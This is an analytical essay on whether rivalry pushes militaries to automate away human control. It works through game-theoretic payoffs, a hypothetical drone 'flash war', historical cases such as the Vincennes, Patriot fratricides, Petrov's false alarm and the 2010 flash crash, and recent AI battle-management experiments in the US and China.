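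A military may also automate because of what it expects its rival to do. Even if a general is confident that his rival would rather keep people in control, the rival may automate first if it thinks that he is about to automate. Public warnings of a race can therefore help cause one. In 2020 Will Roper, the US Air Force's chief buyer of equipment, warned against falling behind in a "digital arms race with China". Americans would probably take this as a plea for money, but a Chinese officer might conclude that the United States was about to automate. Scharre advises governments to avoid such messages. CNAS (2019), the think tank where he works, likewise warned that the perception of a race was more dangerous than falling behind, because it would push every country to deploy unsafe systems.

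Writers on the American side disagree about how far China would go in giving up human control. The opinion article in The Cipher Brief opens by claiming that America's adversaries are moving towards machine speed faster than the United States, but its argument later rests on what they "may" be willing to do. Kania thought it possible that the PLA would be readier to remove people, while Arostegui expected political oversight to slow it down. An American planner would choose a high *p* if they believed The Cipher Brief and a low one if they believed Arostegui.

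Secrecy makes such disagreements hard to settle. Altmann and Sauer point out that a remotely controlled weapon and an autonomous one can look identical from the outside and may differ only by a checkbox on the operator's screen. No state would let a rival inspect its weapons software, and even if one did, it could change the setting back within minutes after the inspectors left.

The same checkbox also makes waiting less risky. A force that has built and tested an automatic mode can keep people in charge during peacetime and switch over if its rival does. That lowers *l*, because the force would not stay behind for long. But the rival knows the force could automate on the first night of a war, so it can infer little from peacetime restraint about what would happen then.

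Knowing what the rival is doing would help most in the high-cost version, where a government confident of its rival's restraint would have no reason to automate. In the low-cost version, this knowledge would not be enough, because a government does better by automating even when its rival is certain to hold back. Inspection would also have to change the payoffs. If each side could detect automation quickly and respond, the cheat's advantage and the victim's loss would both be brief. Suppose that cuts *v* from 4 to 0.5 and *l* from 6 to 3.5. The payoff from automating alone is then −0.5, and restraint is stable as long as each side thinks the other more likely than not to hold back.

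In the game, both sides value human control equally, but Work asked about a rival that values it less. If one government thinks it loses nothing by automating, it will automate whatever the other does. The other may value human control highly and sincerely want to keep it, but it now gets −6 if it does and −5.5 if it automates, so it will automate too.

### How a flash war would unfold

A flash war is unintended fighting, or an unintended escalation of fighting, that automated systems cause by reacting to each other faster than people can stop them. Altmann and Sauer describe how one might begin. Two countries in a severe crisis have placed swarms of armed drones close together, and each expects to lose its swarm if it does not react at once. Extending their example with invented timings gives the following sequence:

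1. Sunlight glints off one of A's drones, and B's software classifies the flash as a rocket launch.
2. Half a second later, B's software orders its drones to fire before A can destroy them.
3. A's sensors detect real missiles. A's software returns fire, exactly as its programmers intended.
4. B's software treats the return fire as proof that the first warning was correct, and calls in a neighbouring swarm. A's software does the same.
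5. After 30 seconds, officers on both sides finish reading the first alerts. They have already lost hundreds of drones, and both forces are jamming the radio links that would carry an order to stop.
6. After ten minutes, the two heads of government receive reports. B's records show that A launched first, while A's records show an unprovoked attack by B.

B's false alarm led to a real attack, so every sensor reading from the third step onwards was accurate, and nothing malfunctioned after the first half-second. Each leader would have genuine evidence that the other side started the fighting, although an investigation might establish the truth a month later.

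Neither country could have found the problem through testing, because secrecy meant each could test only its own software. Even without secrecy, the number of possible interactions would make testing difficult. If the two programs take turns choosing from just four moves, there are more than a million possible sequences of ten moves.

Altmann and Sauer give a commercial example of programs driving each other to an absurd result. In April 2011 the pricing software of two sellers on Amazon raised the price of an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million. But this took weeks, so the sellers could have caught it by checking their prices. High-speed trading, which contributed to the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, is a closer match for combat, although an army cannot halt its enemy the way an exchange can halt trading.

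A flash war could also stay small. The drones in the example can destroy only what is within range, and they eventually run out of ammunition. The fighting grows into a larger war only if the software also controls other forces or if leaders choose to widen it. Designers could reduce the danger by letting drones dodge at once but fire only after a second sensor has confirmed the attack. Altmann and Sauer report a related argument from supporters of autonomous weapons, that a machine can hold its fire because it has no instinct for self-preservation. Losing 50 cheap drones to a surprise attack may be better than starting a war over a misread reflection, but waiting is much less attractive for a ship with 300 sailors on board.

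The greater danger may be that conventional drones make nuclear war more likely even without attacking nuclear weapons. During the Cold War, people had 10 to 30 minutes to check a warning of ballistic missiles, and they used that time to discover several false alarms. Horowitz describes how fast conventional fighting could weaken such safeguards. A government that fears losing a conventional war within hours may decide to launch its nuclear missiles on warning, before the first enemy warhead lands, or give lower commanders advance permission to fire them.

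### Why armed forces may hold on to control

Horowitz nevertheless doubts that competition will push governments as far as these scenarios suggest. He published the article "When Speed Kills" in 2019, and discussed both faster operations and reduced human control in a talk introduced by GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*. NTI's *Risky Business* records his warning that fighting at machine speed can bring a quicker defeat as well as a quicker victory, a risk that gives generals who recognize it a reason to hesitate before automating.

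Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that some predictions of nuclear danger from AI assume states will act contrary to how militaries usually think. "Militaries want their systems to work," he writes, and an algorithm that fails outside its training data does not work. Commanders want full control of their weapons, especially weapons of mass destruction, and political leaders avoid commitments that would stop them from making their own decisions about escalation. In the game, these preferences raise *k* and *K*, which makes restraint easier to sustain.

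Scharre accepts that militaries want reliable systems and control over their own forces, but he doubts that this always prevents shortcuts. He gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Its programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager blamed the rush to meet a funding deadline. The US military had taken shortcuts on safety without a close rival, so a real race could make the problem worse.

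Horowitz's argument is also strongest for nuclear weapons, the subject of his 2026 article. Losing control of a nuclear missile could destroy a country, whereas a small drone might kill a few people. A government could sensibly automate thousands of drones and still refuse to automate its nuclear missiles. Scharre's prediction could then come true across much of a conventional battlefield even if Horowitz is right about nuclear command.

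Some automation would also help people stay in control. If software detected a missile launch in one minute instead of four, a president would have three more minutes to decide whether the warning was real. Horowitz thinks this could reduce the pressure to respond hastily. Rivals competing to detect attacks sooner would then have more time to make decisions, unlike rivals competing to fire faster.

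He expects people to trust AI too much at first, then too little after disappointments, and finally as much as its performance warrants. As an example of too little trust, he cites the American Civil War, in which leading Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to breech-loading and repeating rifles that were already mature. They adopted the better weapons late even though they were fighting for their country's survival, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that competition forces armies to take up every advantage.

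The first period is the most dangerous. Suppose two governments face the high-cost version of the game, but early demonstrations convince them they are in the low-cost one. Both will automate expecting −3 and get −5.5, when both could have had 0. Horowitz notes that faster technical progress might shorten this period by making systems reliable sooner, while very slow progress might keep them out of service. He sees the greatest risk in between, when systems are good enough to attract buyers but still unreliable.

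Horowitz also expects governments to differ in their willingness to automate. A state that is confident its nuclear forces could survive a first strike has little reason to risk automation. North Korea or Pakistan might be more tempted if they thought their weapons were vulnerable. Autocrats also often distrust their own soldiers, and automation would let a loyal few command a robotic force from a central post. It may therefore shift control from officers to the ruler. An autocrat's eagerness to automate could leave a more cautious rival with no good choice. Horowitz presents all this as theory because states have only begun to bring modern AI into their nuclear systems, and there is too little evidence to test it.

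### Machines as better commanders

Scharre and Horowitz both treat the loss of human control as a drawback, but Andrew Hill and Steve Gerras partly disagree. In the last part of a series for the US Army War College's journal, Hill and Gerras (2024) describe the rise of "empowered military AI" as inevitable and urge the United States to prepare for it by changing how it buys and adopts technology. They argue that human intuition is not indispensable, however much people might wish it were, and they defended this view in *Beyond Intuition*, a War Room podcast.

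If they are right, a country that gives machines more authority may sacrifice nothing. Its decisions would become faster and better, and *k* could even be negative. *K* would not become negative as a result, because two excellent programs could still start a war by reacting to each other, just as two competent armies can blunder into one. With *k* at −1 and *K* still at 3, automating alone would yield 5, so both sides would automate and end up at −3. Better machines would make the race harder to resist without making it safe. Hill and Gerras themselves call for "robust and intelligent arms control", which would be unnecessary if good judgment by each machine were enough.

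In *Alien Oracles*, Hill and Blair (2025) extend Hill's earlier case to plans that people cannot understand. The paper begins with Ulysses Grant's decision in 1863 to march deep into enemy territory without supply lines to take Vicksburg. William Sherman, one of the best Union generals, predicted defeat, but Grant won. An army that lets experts veto every strange plan will therefore miss some victories. But one famous success does not show how often such objections are right, and the plan that Sherman misjudged came from another human general.

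Other researchers at the Army War College disagree with Hill and Gerras, arguing in the Modern War Institute's *Neocentaur* that command requires a kind of judgment only people have. They prefer to combine people with AI. Contributors to Military Strategy Magazine use experiments at the same college to question whether language models, as armies now use them, suit operational and strategic planning. This dispute matters to the game because it is about the size of *k*. If Hill's critics are right, an army that removes its commanders will make worse decisions, and its rival will have less to fear.

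### The argument in writing on AI risk

Writers concerned with catastrophic risks from AI often treat the military race as one case of a broader problem. In their 2023 paper *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and his colleagues listed an "AI race" as one of four main sources of danger. They applied similar reasoning to armies that automate and companies that release AI systems too early because they fear their rivals. The comparison is useful but limited, because a government can impose a safety rule on all the companies in its territory, while no one can impose one on rival states.

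An open letter that AI researchers signed in 2015 made the stronger claim that if any major power pushed ahead with AI weapons, a global arms race would be "virtually inevitable". In both versions of the game in the table, one side does automate if the other does. But a government would not follow if it believed that two automated forces were more dangerous than falling behind, so the letter's prediction depends on how governments judge that danger.

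*Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents governing these weapons as practice for governing artificial general intelligence. Both tasks require adversaries to cooperate, and both involve systems whose safety problems may grow as they become more capable. Success with weapons would give governments experience and a precedent, while failure might lead them to conclude that such cooperation is impossible.

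### People who stay but stop deciding

In the game, a government weighs the risks and deliberately removes people from a task. Human control can also disappear without anyone deciding to give it up. If a program proposes 25 per cent more targets every year and the number of officers stays the same, an officer who began with 20 minutes for each target has about two minutes after ten years, even though the rules still require a person to approve every attack.

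In *Four Battlegrounds*, Scharre expects militaries to give up decisions "little by little". This might happen with swarms. A commander usually directs three to five smaller units, because one person cannot manage a hundred subordinates directly. Software can, so a swarm does not need intermediate levels of command. A commander could still set the swarm's goals and intervene, but would leave its movements to the software. As the software improved, the commander might let it choose targets, and later let it decide when to attack. Scharre thought in 2023 that a battlefield beyond human control would take decades to develop, if it happened at all.

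Competition may encourage this erosion, but a shortage of staff, a run of good results or boredom can have the same effect on the officer with two minutes for each target. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, makes the erosion worse. The better the program becomes, the less often he finds a mistake and the less reason he sees to look for one. An agreement that removed all fear of the rival would still leave him with these reasons to check less.

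A contributor to The Cipher Brief asks what the person in the loop does. If he repeats the machine's work, the force loses much of the time it hoped to save, and if he does not, his approval may mean little. This dilemma is real but overstated, because checking an answer is often quicker than finding it. An officer may need an hour to find a launcher in a thousand photographs but only a minute to see that the program has mistaken a school bus for one. The dilemma is much harder to avoid where checking takes as long as the original work, as with a complex battle plan.

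Erosion of human control is also harder for a rival to see than a decision to automate. Bode, in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, describes long-standing concern that people are playing a smaller part in decisions to use force, and notes that weapons are only one of many military uses of AI. Altmann and Sauer propose that weapons keep secure records of the data exchanged between machine and operator, so that investigators could later check whether a person had been in control. Such a record could not show what an officer understood when he pressed the button, even if it showed that he pressed it four seconds after the target appeared on his screen.

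## Accidents and speed races with earlier automated systems

For more than 40 years, some weapons have been able to fire without a person's approval. Over the same period, two nuclear powers had to plan for attacks that could arrive within half an hour, and trading firms raced to react in thousandths of a second. Each case can be used to test part of the argument about speed and human control, although none was a war between automated forces.

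### The USS Vincennes

Scharre uses the Aegis warship defence system as an example of a weapon with a person on the loop, but the crew can also set it only to recommend a shot. On 3 July 1988, one of the Phalanx guns on the American cruiser USS Vincennes was out of order. The other was in automatic mode with "hold fire" switched on, so the crew could have let it defend the ship in the last seconds of an attack by switching "hold fire" off.

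That day the Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. A crew member pressed the button that authorised firing. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry used the ship's data tapes to reconstruct what happened, and the US Department of Defense published it as *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

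The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off, 27 minutes late, from an airfield that the Iranian military also used. Just over seven minutes passed between the first radar contact and the decision to fire. Captain Rogers knew of a possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds of that time, and he was mostly watching the gunboats. One of the ship's guns had jammed, so the ship made hard turns at 30 knots to aim the other, throwing books and equipment off the desks.

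An operator sent a radio query to the aircraft's transponder, a device that replies with a code. But he left his equipment aimed at the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on, and it probably picked up a reply from a military aircraft on the ground. He announced that the aircraft was an F-14 fighter. Other members of the crew then gave Rogers information that the ship's own computer contradicted.

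| | What Rogers heard | What the inquiry established |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder | A military code used by Iranian F-14s | A civilian code for the whole flight |
| Height | Falling | Rising, to almost 13,000 feet at launch |
| Speed | Increasing | Nearly steady, at 371 to 385 knots over the last six miles |
| Course | Off its route and moving into an attack position | Inside the civilian air corridor, 3.4 miles from its centre line |

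Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that Rogers "might not have engaged" if he had relied only on its data. This is evidence for more automation, since people distorted accurate information before it reached the captain. But Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that nobody had ever claimed Aegis could identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. If the crew had set Aegis to fire at any unidentified aircraft that came within ten miles and that ignored warnings, it would have shot down the airliner without malfunctioning.

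Time was short, but some of the mistakes could have been corrected in a moment. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, noted that the air defence officer could have seen that the aircraft was climbing by glancing at the screen in front of him. The officer instead passed on a subordinate's shouted reports. Medical specialists whom Fogarty consulted thought that the subordinate, convinced he was watching an F-14, had unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief. Crist believed the false report of a dive may have been pivotal. Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because an aircraft at that height could still have attacked.

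Crew members on another American ship, the USS Sides, about 18 miles away, recognised the aircraft as a civilian flight, and their captain judged it no threat. They had about as long to decide as the Vincennes's crew. But the Sides was not in a gunfight, and the aircraft was not flying towards it, so we cannot separate the effect of stress from that of danger by comparing the two ships.

Faster weapons would not have helped Rogers, because identifying the aircraft was the slow step. Fogarty observed that the Navy's weapons could "often react more quickly than sensors can evaluate". More time to identify the aircraft would have helped, and Rogers did allow some. He had planned to fire at 20 miles but waited until 10 because his ship had not detected a fighter's radar.

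The first official account was wrong as well. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe described an aircraft diving from between 7,000 and 9,000 feet. Members of the crew remembered 7,800 feet, and Fogarty traced that figure to the wreckage, which fell through that height 33 seconds after the missile hit. His report corrected the record more than three weeks later, but leaders trying to stop a flash war would have to act on the first account.

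### The Patriot deaths of 2003

Patriot, the US Army's main air defence system, has two modes. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each shot, and in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot crews fired at nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

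The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March when Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (Ministry of Defence, 2004) summarises the RAF board of inquiry, which named eight contributory factors. The computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered types from all over the world, so it was broad enough to fit a Tornado descending to land. The aircraft's transponder had failed without any warning to its crew. The battery had not loaded one set of identification codes, and it had only a radio relay to headquarters because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States.

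The board also blamed training that taught crews to react quickly and trust the system. If the crew had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed. Waiting would therefore have been better than firing quickly, although it could have killed the crew if the target had really been a missile. US Central Command was less critical and found that the crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

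John Hawley, an Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes the second accident in *Patriot Wars* (2017). He writes that commanders responded to the loss of the Tornado by putting launchers on standby. The system stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready, which was supposed to give people a chance to check again before it fired.

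Then radar interference created a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted to prepare to fire, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries under him were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired automatically. Its interceptor flew towards the false track, searched for a target with its own seeker and found the F/A-18.

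The crew in the Tornado case made a decision, according to the inquiry, though Hawley's account implies that Patriot units were already using automatic mode. The person who set off the launch in the F/A-18 case did not mean to. An Army board still recommended reprimanding him because he could have aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this judgment relied on hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

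The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's "largely automatic" operating procedure suited heavy missile attacks but not the war it was used in. In 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while only nine ballistic missiles threatened the areas that Patriot was defending. Patriot wrongly engaged two aircraft, an error rate of about 0.005 per cent of sorties, but those mistakes made up 18 per cent of its 11 engagements. Even a very accurate system can make mistakes in a large share of its engagements when real targets are rare. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and Patriot had made the same two mistakes, they would have made up only 0.2 per cent of engagements.

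The history of Patriot's automatic mode does not fit a simple race between rivals. Hawley reports that engineers adapted the mode from Safeguard, a 1970s American defense against nuclear missiles, for which accepting a high risk of error made sense. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army advised crews not to use automatic mode. They switched to it during the Gulf War of 1991 because ballistic missiles left too little time for people to manage each interception. The Army was confident after the war, and it gave crews less training and relied on the mode more. Hawley had warned against this in an unpublished paper in 1992. He has an interest in being proved right, but the Defense Science Board also concluded that operators needed more control.

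Patriot's history therefore supports part of Scharre's argument, because a faster threat did push people out of individual decisions. But complacency caused much of the harm. Major General Michael Vane, who requested the Army's later study, worried about "unwarranted trust in automation", a phrase quoted in Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*. Hawley concludes that a badly trained crew makes an automated system fully automatic in practice, whatever its official mode.

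After the second accident, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that this effectively took Patriot out of the war, since ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to ask permission. No more ballistic missiles came, so the rule was never tested against one. He still favours a high level of automation against a mass missile attack, provided that crews know when to distrust it.

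### The Soviet false alarm and Perimeter

Nuclear forces had longer to respond, but missing the deadline would have been far worse. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system Oko reported an American missile launch. Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None* explains that the moment was dangerous because the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board three weeks earlier and feared retaliation.

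The system reported five missiles in total, but the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The satellites had apparently misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket engines. In later interviews, Petrov said that he doubted the United States would begin a nuclear war with only five missiles, that he did not fully trust the new system, and that ground radar had not confirmed an attack.

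Petrov could not launch missiles, only decide what to report, and senior officers might have waited for radar confirmation whatever he told them. The story also depends heavily on his own memory. Even so, it shows a person adding a judgment that Oko, which was designed to detect launches, did not make. Petrov asked whether an attack of that size made sense. Software could have applied the same test, but only if a programmer had thought of it beforehand.

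American warning systems produced similar errors. In November 1979 a training scenario appeared on live warning displays as a massive Soviet attack, and in June 1980 a faulty computer chip generated false reports of incoming missiles. Both times, officers checked the warning against data from other sensors and found no attack.

The Soviet Union did automate part of its nuclear response with Perimeter, a system that entered service in 1985 and was meant to ensure retaliation if an American strike killed the country's leaders. According to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), officials could activate the system in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions and the links to the high command failed, authority to retaliate would pass to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could launch rockets that would fly across the country and broadcast firing orders to the remaining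 missiles.

According to Hoffman, Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version of Perimeter and rejected it. Outsiders cannot fully verify how Perimeter works, and the officers in the bunker might have done little more than follow instructions. But if his account is right, the United States and the Soviet Union both kept a person between the warning and the launch, even though each feared a surprise attack. Some nuclear powers have since publicly pledged to keep people in the launch decision.

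Perimeter may even have reduced the pressure to act quickly. A leader who believes his missiles will be useless once he is dead has a reason to launch them on warning. If he knows that retaliation will follow anyway, he can wait to see whether the warning is real. In that case, automation gave leaders more time to decide, as Horowitz argues earlier detection could.

These cases count against the idea that rivalry always leads to automation, but they do not show what armies will do when they have much less time to decide. Petrov had minutes, which is long enough for a person to make a judgment, and the stakes were nuclear, where Horowitz's case for restraint is strongest. A drone commander with half a second to decide and cheap aircraft to lose has less time for judgment and less reason for restraint.

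### The flash crash

The best-recorded case of automated systems driving one another to a result nobody wanted is the crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. The two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a joint reconstruction that September. It centres on futures contracts, which let investors bet on or insure against changes in an index of 500 large companies.

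| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. It aims to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-speed trading firms, which have bought some of the contracts, begin selling them. The price falls by about 3 per cent |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | These firms trade more than 27,000 contracts, largely with one another, but add only about 200 to their combined holdings. The price falls by another 1.7 per cent |
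| 2:45:28 | The futures exchange's computer stops trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, the price steadies, and it soon begins to rise |
| 2:45 to 3:00 | Many buyers have withdrawn from the market for individual shares, and some shares trade for a cent or for $100,000 |
| Later | Exchanges cancel more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices |

The selling program sold faster when trading volume was high, on the assumption that the market could absorb more contracts. But much of the volume came from fast traders passing the same contracts back and forth. Their trading made the program sell faster, which gave them more contracts to pass on. Each program was following its instructions, and Altmann and Sauer's flash war would work in the same way.

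People still dispute the cause. Some researchers and the futures exchange blamed the mutual fund's program less, and in 2015 American authorities charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing fake orders that contributed to the crash. It is clearer that the pause stopped the fall in futures, but individual shares continued to trade at absurd prices for several minutes.

A program triggered the pause, without an order from any official, when it detected that further orders would push the price too far. The pause lasted five seconds, too short for traders to take in much new information. It worked because it stopped everyone at once and gave buyers time to return. This suggests that an automated safeguard can sometimes control automated systems when people are too slow to.

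War has no outside authority to impose such a pause. As Foreign Policy (2018) put it, "battlefields lack these fail-safes". Two armies could program their drones to hold fire for five seconds after a first exchange of shots, but each would have to trust that the other had done the same. An army that paused alone would give its enemy five seconds to attack without return fire. Armies also can't undo the sinking of a ship afterwards, as exchanges could cancel the worst trades.

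### The race in trading speed

The flash crash shows how fast trading programs can interact. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim studied why firms made them so fast. They examined a futures contract traded in Chicago and a fund traded in New York, which both track the same index of large companies. When the price changes in one city, the price in the other is briefly out of date. The first firm to notice can trade at the old price and make an almost certain profit, while a firm that arrives a thousandth of a second later gets nothing.

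Firms spent heavily to be first. One company laid a new cable between Chicago and New York, at a cost of about $300 million, to cut a signal's round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13. Microwave links were soon faster. The typical profit opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and seven milliseconds by 2011.

Yet the typical opportunity was worth about as much in 2011 as in 2005. The number of opportunities rose and fell with market volatility, and the firms' speed had no clear effect on it. Becoming faster changed who won each opportunity but not how much it was worth. Suppose ten firms compete for $1 million a year and each spends $50,000 to halve its reaction time. They still share the same $1 million but have spent $500,000 between them, and any firm that refused to spend would have won nothing.

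This is the closest real example of Scharre's "arms race in speed", and it fits the low-cost version of the two-player game. No person can approve a trade in seven milliseconds, so competing firms took people out of individual decisions altogether and had them write the programs and set limits instead.

The comparison with war is limited, even apart from the question of a referee. Traders compete for thousands of small profits a day, so a firm soon learns whether speed pays, but armies fight rarely and may act for years on a guess about its value. Being first also matters more than almost anything else in this kind of trading, because prices are public and their meaning is obvious. A commander has to work out whether the object on his screen is a missile or an airliner before acting. The trading race is therefore good evidence about interceptors and jammers, but poor evidence about choosing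 targets or planning a campaign.

Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed replacing continuous trading with auctions held at short intervals, perhaps once a second. Orders arriving within the same interval would compete on price, so a lead of a millisecond would rarely matter. This would remove the reason to race, so firms would not need to restrain themselves. But an outside authority would again have to impose the rule.

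### What famous failures leave out

In both the Vincennes and the Patriot cases, identifying the target was harder than firing in time. The people involved also relied on a single account of events. Rogers heard the same mistaken story from several officers who had been listening to one another, and the crew that shot down the Tornado had poor communications with anyone who had a wider view. By contrast, Petrov and the American warning officers could check an alarm against other information. A person in the loop seems to help most when they have both independent information and time to use it.

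Official explanations of accidents often start with the crew. After the destroyer USS John S. McCain hit an oil tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors, the Navy first blamed its crew. As Ding (2024) recounts, later investigations also found problems with the ship's navigation software, and the Navy's own review criticised designers for adding automation without considering its effect on operators. Whether an inquiry finds "human error" may therefore depend as much on when it takes place as on what went wrong.

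The choice of cases can also mislead. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of automation in air defence, examines the Vincennes, the Patriot accidents and the destruction of airliners over Ukraine in 2014 and Iran in 2020. In every case, someone shot down the wrong aircraft. Studying these cases can help explain how such accidents happen, but not how common they are. The Patriot batteries that killed three airmen in 2003 also engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened their areas, and the Defense Science Board counted eight certain successes and one probable one.

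Accidents caused by too little automation attract less attention in this debate. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. The ship's close-in gun was on standby, nobody fired at the missiles, and 37 sailors died. The Navy then made clear to its captains that they did not have to wait for an attacker to shoot first. Fogarty listed the Stark among the influences on Rogers's mistaken decision to fire a year later. Judging by the Vincennes alone would suggest that crews should wait longer before firing, the opposite of what the Stark suggests.

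A fair comparison would need the hours crews spent in each mode, the threats they faced and the mistakes they made, which armed forces rarely publish. Experiments on automation bias can at least vary one condition at a time. The record of nuclear false alarms has the opposite selection bias, because an alarm that no one recognised as false might have started a war that left no historians to record it. In every known case, someone recognised the mistake.

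## Wargames, experiments and surveys

Wargames and experiments avoid the selection bias of accident records, but they are less realistic because nobody dies when a wargame player or a volunteer in an online study makes a mistake.

### The DASH experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force held a series of experiments in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). They tested software for battle management, the work of deciding which aircraft and weapons to send against which threats.

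For the first DASH, programmers from industry and an Air Force unit spent two weeks building AI tools, which staff officers then tried in a wargame while still making the decisions themselves. According to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*, the Air Force said the tools made the staff's decisions seven times faster.

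In the second experiment, held that summer, software produced recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as teams without it (Henley 2025, *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed, accuracy*). Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each option would need 50 minutes to review the 300 for a single problem. Most of the options are therefore useful only if software also ranks them, and the ranking then largely determines which one the officer chooses.

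The third experiment, in September 2025, compared software with people most directly. The Air Force Test Center's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* gives these results:

| | Human planners | AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce courses of action | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute |
| Share that were viable and tactically valid | 48% | 97% for the best tools |

A course of action is a proposed plan that covers details such as routes, fuel, timing and risk. If the people took 19 minutes per plan, they produced a usable one about every 40 minutes, and the best software produced one about every minute. These figures are rough, because the Test Center also describes the tools as "up to 90% faster", which would cut 19 minutes to about two.

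The table compares the best tools with typical people, which overstates the software's advantage. If six equally good tools each produced a valid plan 85 per cent of the time and each attempted 30 problems, the top score would average about 93 per cent through luck alone. Air Force training also does not usually cover this scenario, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), so the people may have done worse than they would on familiar work. Neither point comes close to explaining a gap of 49 percentage points, so the software was probably both faster and better at this task.

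The experiment compared software with people, but a force could use both. If the software takes one minute to write a plan and an officer takes four to check it, the plan is ready in five minutes instead of 19. Removing the officer would save only another four minutes. However, officers whose own plans were unusable half the time may not be good at spotting an unusable plan from a machine.

The evidence on longer-term planning by army staffs is mostly observational. Contributors to the Modern War Institute describe a staff that used AI to extract the main tasks and constraints from its orders. The operations officer began with a working draft instead of a folder of notes, but people still had to confirm the tasks, question the assumptions and assess the risks. *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares three designs for a staff built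 around AI. It favours the "adaptive" design and finds that small staffs produce better options faster than large ones. It also recommends having officers who can take over when networks fail, because it predicts that China will attack those networks. An experiment in Las Vegas had working communications, so it did not measure how much of the speed would remain under such attacks.

### The Chinese digital chief of staff

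In April 2026, news outlets reported that a Chinese "digital chief of staff" had beaten experienced officers by 43 per cent. CW Pakistan's *China Deploys Battlefield AI Command System That Outperforms Human Commanders* (2026) traces the claim to a paper of 12 March in the journal *Command Control & Simulation*. The paper's lead author, Bo Huang, works at the PLA's National University of Defence Technology. His team built a language model into a battalion's command software and tested it against five military experts in a simulated landing on a defended beach. The experts had served for an average of 12 years and had researched amphibious warfare.

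The system looks for important facts that the commander does not have. In the simulation, it detected an enemy armoured battalion on the move, compared this with military doctrine and identified that the location of the enemy's reserves, which could have been waiting in ambush, was unknown. La República's *China prueba una IA militar que toma decisiones en combate más rápido* (2026) reports that within seconds the system had assigned reconnaissance units to find them. *Inteligența artificială militară a Chinei i-a depășit pe comandanții umani*, from the Romanian broadcaster Digi24, reports that the system only recommended sending them. This discrepancy concerns the most important detail in the story for the question of human control.

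They also disagree about what the 43 per cent measures. CW Pakistan writes that the command team acted 43 per cent faster than before, which compares officers with the system to officers without it. The news site Ean Libya writes that the system itself decided 43 per cent faster than the officers. Digi24 gives both versions. If CW Pakistan is right, the trial supports giving officers better tools but did not test replacing them.

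The 43 per cent figure is ambiguous too. A decision that used to take 100 seconds would take 57 if the time fell by 43 per cent, but 70 if the speed rose by 43 per cent. La República also reports that response time fell by almost half, which fits the first reading.

Five people is a very small sample. If officers and software were equally fast, each officer would have an even chance of being slower. All five would be slower by luck about 3 per cent of the time, and at least four of the five about 19 per cent of the time. So even if all five were slower, that would be only fair evidence of a difference, and it would apply to one landing, in a simulator, judged by the team that built the system. The other headline figure, that the system recalled vital data with more than 90 per cent accuracy under jamming, measures memory. Computers remember stored data better than tired people do, but this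 doesn't show that the system would command well.

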